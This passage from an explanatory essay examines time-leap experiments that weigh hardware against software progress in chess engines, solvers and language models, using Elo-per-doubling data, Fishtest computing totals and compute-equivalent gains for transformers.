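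The error can be large. In Whitfill's simulations, algorithms improved by 45% a year, but the regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions. One remedy Whitfill suggests is an experiment in which the researcher assigns the computing power or the algorithm. Time-leap experiments do this, since the tester decides which program runs on which computer.

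## Does the winner depend on the level of performance?

In chess, the winner seems to depend on the level of performance. Paul Christiano estimates that hardware did more than software to make the playing strength of 1995 cheap, while software did more to make the strength of 2015 possible. A single time-leap experiment can't show this because it compares hardware and software at only one level of play.

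### Two matches at two levels

The two matches Christiano proposed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* measure the compute factor at different levels of play. The first uses the level the old engine reaches on its own machine, and the second uses the level the new engine reaches on its own machine.

If C_old(L) is the computation per move that the old program needs to play at level L, and C_new(L) is what the new program needs, the factor is

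S(L) = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

In Christiano's made-up example, S is 100 at the old engine's level of performance and 10,000 at the new engine's. The second is 100 times the first, and that factor of 100 is the gain from adaptation, which means making better use of bigger computers.

The first factor may understate software progress, because programmers largely stop optimizing for small computers once bigger ones arrive. Christiano would therefore let the tester use whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny machine, even if it isn't the current champion. Ideally, a team would still be improving that engine for tiny machines.

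A time leap tests the level L that the new program reaches on the old machine. The old program needs S(L) times as much computation as the new program to reach L, and the new machine supplies H times as much as the old one. New-on-old therefore wins if S(L) is greater than H. L is higher than the level the old program reaches on the old machine and lower than the level the new program reaches on the new machine, and the winner could be different at either of those levels.

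### Fritz and Stockfish 8

Christiano later gave figures for Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8. A team could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on computing than the winner did if it had modern software, or well over 1,000 times less if it had modern hardware. At this level, hardware cut the cost by a factor at least 20 times as large as software did. On a logarithmic scale, software's share of the combined saving is at most 36%.

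At the strength of 2015, the order reverses, and software contributes more than hardware. Modern hardware still provides the same amount of computation for less than a thousandth of the price, but the old program can't realistically reach that strength with any amount of computation. The software factor is therefore enormous, but nobody can quantify it, just as nobody knows how long the old MIP codes would have needed for the problems they never finished.

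These figures rest on a forum comment by Christiano, who took them from hippke's graphs. The comment doesn't explain the calculation. The ratio also depends on which old champion is chosen, and Christiano added that it would be much more extreme for Deep Blue, which won with far more hardware than Fritz had.

The results for Rebel 6 allow a rough check of Christiano's figure of 50. Rebel earned its rating of 2415 with 180 seconds per move. On a 90 MHz Pentium, Stockfish 8 would search about 167,000 nodes in 22.5 seconds, or 1.34 million in 180 seconds. On the ladder in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, it needs only about 16,000 nodes to reach 2415, which is fewer by a factor of about 85. If the two rating scales differ by 100 points in either direction, the factor is between 65 and 120. Christiano's figure is therefore plausible, and both 50 and 85 are below the 200-fold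 gain in single-core speed.

Rebel on a modern processor needed about 800 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, well above 200. This looks like the same reversal, but Stockfish 13 is much stronger than Stockfish 8, so some of the increase from 85 to 800 must come from the change of opponent.

### What a doubling is worth

The winner can change because extra speed adds fewer Elo points the faster an engine already is. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, play copies of itself that searched half as many nodes. The table shows six of the thirteen matches.

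| Nodes per move | Gain from doubling | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 Elo | 16% |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 | 27% |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 43% |
| 2 million against 1 million | 93 | 57% |
| 4 million against 2 million | 79 | 61% |
| 16 million against 8 million | 68 | 67% |

hippke's copy of these results ends at 79, but Laskos later added two more doublings, worth 78 and 68. Laskos also found a rule of thumb for the gain, where N is the number of nodes per move and ln is the natural logarithm:

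gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

At 4 million nodes this gives 78 Elo, almost exactly the measured value. It is less accurate for very small searches.

Suppose a new computer is eight times as fast as the old one, which is three doublings, and a new program is 300 Elo stronger than the old one at any speed. For an engine that searches 2,000 nodes per move on the old computer, the three doublings add 303 + 280 + 237 = 820 Elo, much more than the new program adds. For an engine that starts at 2 million nodes per move, they add 79 + 78 + 68 = 225 Elo, which is less than the new program adds.

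Something close to this happened with two recent versions of Stockfish. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 165 Elo in games of 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and by 164 in games six times as long. The games began from openings that favour one side, which makes draws rarer. Giving Stockfish 14 four times as much time recovered 124 points in the short games, or 62 per doubling, but only 76 in the long games, or 38 per doubling. The time factor it needed to catch up therefore rose from 6 to an extrapolated 16, although the lead was almost the same.

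According to the announcement of Stockfish 17, users of version 14 can get the same quality of analysis at least 6 times as fast by upgrading. These results suggest the speedup would be larger for long analyses.

### Does hardware matter less over longer periods?

hippke explained the fall in hardware's share, from about 50% over ten years to about 22% over 25, by diminishing returns from faster hardware, which would make software's share grow with the length of the period.

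hippke fitted a curve in which strength depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, and the second logarithm flattens that line. Going from year 10 to year 20 then adds as much strength as going from year 20 to year 40. If software adds a steady number of points per year, hardware is ahead at first and software overtakes it later.

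This argument implies that hardware matters less at later dates, not that it matters less over longer periods. Both of hippke's periods end around 2021, and the longer one starts earlier, when a doubling should have been worth more. Houdini's ladder gives a rough estimate of the effect. Its last three doublings, equal to the eightfold gain in speed from 2013 to 2021, are worth 225 Elo, or 28 per year. Its last 7.6 doublings, equal to a 200-fold gain over 25 years, are worth about 800, or 32 per year. So diminishing returns should have left hardware's yearly contribution about the same over the longer period, or made it slightly larger.

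The drop from 50% to 22% comes mainly from hippke's use of two different ways of calculating the share.

Old engines might still level off sooner than Houdini does, but hippke's figure for Rebel doesn't show that they do. In Rebel's case, hippke attributed 274 Elo to hardware, which over 7.6 doublings is only 36 per doubling, compared with the 80 or so that Hyatt, posting as bob, had measured for the old version of Crafty. So small a gain would suggest that Rebel made poor use of modern speeds, as one would expect of a program written for a Pentium. But Rebel had far less thinking time in the games on the modern machine, so the 274 points can't be the value of 7.6 doublings.

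Direct tests of older engines give much higher values. *Time odds matches*, on the website of Rebel's author, Ed Schröder, reports experiments from October 2021 in which eleven engines played copies of themselves that had twice as much time. The table shows the Elo gain for five of them, from weakest to strongest.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
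| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| ProDeo 3.1 | 2800 | 127 | 92 | 112 | 88 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Differences of ten or twenty points between neighbouring figures may be due to chance. ProDeo, the successor to Rebel, gained at least 88 points from every doubling. Matches between copies exaggerate differences, but even when reduced by the ratio found for Stockfish 3 and 13 (631 to 379), ProDeo's gains average about 63 points per doubling, which is below Hyatt's 80 but well above 36.

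But these gains can't continue indefinitely against other engines. Fruit was rated about 800 points below Stockfish 11. At 115 points per doubling, it would need about seven doublings, or 128 times as much time, to catch up. Yet Fruit lost heavily to an April 2020 version of Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much time. Either self-play inflates Fruit's gains considerably, or the gains start to shrink not far above 16 seconds per move.

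### Adaptation or the limits of chess?

Falling returns could have two causes. An old program may be unable to make good use of a large search, for example because it skips too few moves or has a crude evaluation that extra depth doesn't correct. Returns may also fall because of the limits of chess itself, since as engines approach perfect play, a faster computer has fewer mistakes left to avoid and more games end in draws.

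A commenter on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* asked whether the returns shrink because of the game or because developers tune their engines for smaller searches. hippke replied that the major competitions reward strength in games of up to 90 minutes, but developers mostly test with very fast games, at a few million nodes per move. hippke thought nobody tunes the engines for searches smaller than that.

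The results in *time odds matches* suggest that the limits of chess are the main cause. Fruit, which dates from 2005, gained several times as much from long thinking times on a 2021 computer as Stockfish 14 did. If poor adaptation were the main cause, Fruit should have gained less. Between 83% and 89% of Stockfish 14's games were drawn, compared with 36% to 44% of Fruit's.

But strength alone doesn't determine how much an engine gains from extra time. *Useful data* includes a tournament in which versions 7 to 15 of Stockfish each played once with normal time and once with 20% more. The extra time added 38 Elo to version 7 and 40 to version 11, although version 11 was 231 points stronger. It added only 28 to version 13 and 25 to version 15. The drop came after Stockfish began to use a neural network for evaluation. Perhaps the network's evaluation captures things about a position that earlier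 versions could find only by searching.

Returns can also be small when an engine is very far from perfect. In *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, Blass (2018) found that Stockfish gained only 40 Elo when its search doubled from 100 to 200 nodes per move. It gained 286 from 3,125 to 6,250 nodes, and 286 again from the next doubling. From 51 million to 102 million, it gained about 28, though that match had only 100 games. The small gain at 100 nodes must come from the program, because its play had plenty of room to improve. Programs apparently have a range of search sizes in which extra computation helps most, and an old program's range could be lower than a modern one's.

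Nobody knows how far today's engines are from perfect play. Laskos extended the curve for Houdini 3 and estimated a perfect engine's rating on the CCRL scale, first at 4870 and then, after the last doubling, at 4810. Another user added up the rule of thumb and got 4540 to 4590. In 2020, in the thread *Doubling of time control*, Laskos withdrew such estimates because the rating gain from a doubling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. A perfect player that sets no traps might even be rated below imperfect ones, because it would accept draws in games that they would win.

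Blass (2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the best engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling of speed. Better software still produces measurable gains. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses.

Compute factors can separate the two explanations even though Elo can't. Rating differences shrink as programs approach the limit of how well anyone can play, whereas a compute factor depends only on how much computation each program needs to reach the same strength. A tester can therefore find thinking times at which the old and new programs are equally strong, then multiply both times by the same number. If the new program is ten times as efficient at every level, the two will stay equal however many games are drawn. If the new program pulls ahead,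 the explanation is adaptation, because it makes better use of large searches.

The data for Stockfish 14 and 17 already include this test. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game and Stockfish 14 had 60, the new version led by only 7 Elo. When both had six times as long, it led by 63. In games from more balanced openings, it went from 5 points behind to 12 ahead. Draws would have pulled the results towards zero, so they can't explain a growing lead. Adaptation seems to be real, even between versions only three years apart.

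Draws still account for much of the fall in Elo per doubling. The same page gives a second measure, which compares how many pairs of games each engine wins and ignores tied pairs. For Stockfish 14, a doubling was worth 39% less in the long games than in the short ones when measured in ordinary Elo, but 15% less on the second measure.

Other pairs of engines show less sign of adaptation. In hippke's tests, the factor between Stockfish 3 and 13 stayed close to 30 at every thinking time tried. The trend is reversed between Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8. Houdini, the older engine, loses more strength than Stockfish when both search fewer nodes, so Stockfish's advantage is larger on small searches. This may be because Stockfish's developers test it with fast games.

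For the 1990s engines, hippke found the thinking times at which Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 are level at only one point, where Stockfish had 20,000 nodes per move. Repeating the match with a tenth of the thinking time for both sides, and again with ten times as much, would show whether the factor of 800 changes with the level of play. The factor would probably be much lower at a tenth of the time, because Stockfish would have 2,000 nodes per move, where its strength falls off very steeply. Blass suggested chess with rules that exclude draws, or on a larger board, which would test the other explanation. If the best engines gained far more from a doubling in such a game, the small gains in ordinary chess would be due mostly to its draws.

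## Do the swaps count the computing power used to develop the new software?

No, a time-leap experiment changes the computer a program runs on, but not the computers its developers used to design, tune and test it. A modern chess engine running on a Pentium benefits from the test games its developers played on modern machines, and the comparison attributes that benefit to software.

The computing power used to develop a method doesn't matter for Stiller's Team 2, which takes a 2014 method back to 1990. But running new software on old hardware can't show how far programmers would have got if computers had stopped improving, because those programmers would have had only old machines to work with.

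### Ten billion test games

The Stockfish project tests proposed changes through Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play the engine with a change against the engine without it. Testing a change typically takes tens of thousands of games. By June 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games. In its announcement of version 17.1, the Stockfish team called a reliable supply of testing resources "key for the progress of the engine".

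These totals average about a minute of processor time per game, so a test of 40,000 games would take one modern core a month. If that core is 200 times as fast as a 90 MHz Pentium, the same test would take the Pentium 16 years, and all of Fishtest's games would take it about 4 million years.

The tests have to be this large because many improvements are small. If a change makes the engine 2 Elo points stronger, the better version comes out ahead in only 53% of 100-game matches, where the standard error is about 25 points. With 40,000 games, the error falls to 1.25 points and the better version comes out ahead about 95% of the time. A programmer with one Pentium could have recognised large improvements, but would have had to guess about the small ones.

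Wikipedia reports that Stockfish gained 120 Elo in the first 12 months of Fishtest. That suggests testing matters a great deal, though it doesn't separate the effect of the extra computing from that of the ideas being tested. SAT and MIP developers also tune their codes on large collections of problems, but there seem to be no comparable totals for them.

### Computation stored in the program

Some of the computing used in development produces data that becomes part of the program. The developers of Stockfish 19 trained its evaluation network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from the Leela project. Stockfish therefore also benefits from some of the computing that went into Leela.

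In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke pointed out that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it, and suggested training one on today's machines and running it on a very old one. Nearly all the computing in that experiment would happen during training. The match against Rebel 6 already relied a little on such training, since Stockfish 13 uses a neural network.

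Endgame tables are a simpler case. They list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, so an engine can look up the answer instead of searching for it. hippke calls this a trade-off between space and computing. The tables for up to seven pieces take 140 terabytes, and hippke estimates that they add about 50 Elo. Rebel and Stockfish 13 played their match without them.

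In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano asked testers to leave out tables, opening books and learned heuristics if producing them took more computing than the old engine's makers could have afforded, or at least to measure their effect if leaving them out proved impossible. Christiano wanted to know what human research achieves, and knowledge produced by large computers would make research look more productive than it was. For the same reason, Christiano preferred a version of Stockfish without a neural network, and used Stockfish 8 to estimate that modern software would have made winning the 1995 championship 50 times cheaper.

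Switching off the endgame tables solves only part of the problem, because a tester can't also switch off what the developers learned from test games on Fishtest. People wrote the evaluation rules of Stockfish 8 by hand, but the rules contain numbers, such as the value of an advanced pawn, and the search has thresholds for skipping moves. The developers used the test games to set many of these numbers and thresholds.

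### Developing a program on an old budget

One could measure how much development computing contributes by giving two teams the source code of the same 1990s engine and the same number of working hours. One team could use only as much computing as a programmer had in the 1990s, and the other as much as modern developers use. Both finished engines would then play on old hardware, and the difference in their ratings would show how much the extra computing had contributed.

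The difficulty is that today's programmers already know which ideas worked. A team on the small budget would add search techniques that others had proved with modern machines, and so do far better than a real team of the 1990s. AI agents trained on texts about modern engines would have the same advantage.

A version that needs less computing would replay part of Stockfish's history. The tester would take the proposed changes in their original order, accept or reject each after 100 games instead of tens of thousands, and measure the resulting engine's strength. This would show the value of the extra testing, but not the value of the ideas that earlier tests had inspired. Some later changes would also no longer fit the code. Nobody seems to have tried either experiment.

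### What Christiano hoped to learn about AI

If AI systems take over much of AI research, the amount of research could grow much faster than the supply of chips. How fast AI would then improve depends partly on how much the extra research improves software. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from the research group Epoch AI, describes the usual measure of this, called the return to research, or r. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of software by 2ʳ. In the usual model, better AI speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating if r is above 1, but the acceleration fades if r is below 1. Some existing estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

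Calculating r requires both the gain in efficiency and the growth in cumulative research, and a time leap measures only the first. A 50-fold saving in computing is 5.6 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative research on chess engines had doubled five times over the same period, r would be 1.1, and if it had doubled ten times, r would be 0.56. Christiano therefore also offered small prizes for estimates of the total investment in chess engines.

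The computing power used in development biases r upwards. If part of the 50-fold saving came from testing on faster machines, r is too high for a future in which the number of researchers grows but their computing power doesn't, which is the case that matters most to the argument about AI.

Commenters on Christiano's request raised two main objections. One was that chess is atypical. It has a long history with a consistent measure of performance, so anyone who chooses it for its good data also selects for slow, steady progress. The commenter argued that in some other fields a single paper has cut the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude, and in others nearly all the progress has come from hardware. Without a reason to think AI resembles chess, the commenter said, the chess result would be useless.

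Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems people already cared about. He wanted evidence from many fields, including SAT solving and factoring large numbers, and thought that studying several would help someone predict progress in a new one. That is reasonable, but the fields studied so far differ a lot. Even within mathematical programming, the software factor was 9 for LPs and 50 for MIPs, so chess alone is weak evidence about AI.

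The other objection was that neural networks became practical only with new hardware. The commenter cited KataGo, a program that plays Go. On one processor core, with only one simulated line of play per move, it reaches a strong amateur level that older programs couldn't reach on large clusters. It can do this because nearly all its skill comes from earlier training, which would have been implausible on 20-year-old machines. The commenter credited the improvement mainly to hardware, since the search methods are comparatively old.

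Christiano answered that progress in neural networks may still follow patterns similar to those in other software, and said he hadn't seen evidence that it doesn't. hippke added that Leela's strength grows with computing power much as that of traditional engines does. But this is about the computing power used to play, not the power used to train, which is what the objection concerns. In a time leap with KataGo, the new software on old hardware would win easily, but much of the gain credited to software would come from the computers that trained it.

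### From solvers to language models

Ho and colleagues cite the SAT time leap and the LP and MIP results as evidence that algorithms have mattered about as much as hardware. They compare these results with their own estimate that the computing needed for language models to reach a given performance has halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval, about 5 to 14 months). The 50-fold gain for MIPs over 20 years is slower, equivalent to halving the computing needed about every three and a half years.

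The MIP factor covers the computing used to run a finished program, whereas the language-model estimate covers the computing used for training, which a chess time leap leaves out. Studies of language models therefore count a large part of the development computing, though not the failed experiments before the final run.

The swaps can also miss the computing behind a "teacher" model. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training computing. Epoch AI notes that such figures usually leave out the computing used to train the teacher. Swaps involving Stockfish likewise leave out the computing used to train Leela, whose scores Stockfish uses.

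Ho and colleagues also warn against assuming that the saving they estimate is available at every scale. Their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they don't observe a gain that large anywhere in their data. Recent innovations might bring little or no benefit to very small models.

### Training old and new designs at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. They compared how much computing each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At a loss of 3.4 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer, and at the harder level of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. (Both levels exclude the part of the loss that no model can remove.)

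The factor grows because loss falls faster with added computing for transformers than for LSTMs. If the removable loss is aC^(−α) for the old design and bC^(−β) for the new one, where C is the computing used, then the old design needs

(a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

times as much computing to match a new model trained with C. If β were 1.25 times α, for example, training the new model with 100 times as much computing would raise the factor about 3.2 times. If β and α were equal, the factor would stay the same at every scale. That is roughly what the researchers found when they removed several later improvements from the transformer.

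Extending their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. They take that amount of computing as the 2023 level, based on the trend for notable models. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scales. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for ten years of hardware progress. As in chess, software progress may outweigh hardware progress at high levels of performance but not at low ones.

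The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the measured gap. It is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, and Epoch AI points out that the growth of the advantage might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

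In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested individual techniques on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model. In the table, a factor above 1 means the technique saved computing power, and a factor below 1 means it used more.

| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
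| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The researchers expected the two attention techniques to help only at large scale, and both did improve with size. But the other two techniques, which they class as independent of scale, became less useful. All four factors moved towards 1, which could be a side effect of training both sizes for the same number of steps. The published losses also contradict some of the factors. In the larger model, both attention techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the study's definition their factors should be at least 1. The two model sizes are also too close together to establish whether the techniques' benefits depend on scale.

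*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) has the closest parallel to a four-cell table. It combines seven model designs with seven collections of training text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ training operations, newer text saved a factor of 12.0 in computing power and newer designs saved a factor of 3.7, measured on ten fairly easy tests.

According to the post, the two kinds of progress hardly interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But its own figures for computing suggest that the savings overlap. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, while the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year comes to only about 15 over six years.

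The makers of the newest text collections train classifiers to predict which pages will improve a model, and the 10¹⁹ operations don't include the computing used for that training. According to the post, its small models may also understate progress in design, because much of that progress made very large training runs possible.

### How these experiments differ from a hardware swap

All three studies ran old and new designs on modern chips and varied the amount of computing. Limiting the computing simulates an old computer, much as cutting thinking time does in chess. This avoids broken programs and missing instructions, but it also leaves out how well a design suits a particular machine. For example, counting operations misses the advantage a transformer has on graphics processors because it can process a whole text at once during training. An LSTM has to process the text one word or word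 fragment at a time.

Sanderson and colleagues measured another example, FlashAttention, which organises a transformer's calculations around the memory of modern graphics processors. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations needed, so its factor was 1.00. A real swap would have shown the saving on the new machine, but perhaps not on an old one.

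The results also suggest why the computing power used in development matters so much in AI. An improvement that helps only at large scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, so researchers with small computers could discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers a runaway acceleration through software alone less likely for this reason, but doesn't rule it out.

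Some discoveries from small experiments do carry over to larger models. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Contestants used a training method called Muon, which was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. The contest holds the final hardware constant, as a time leap does, and the recorded time excludes the experiments that contestants run beforehand.
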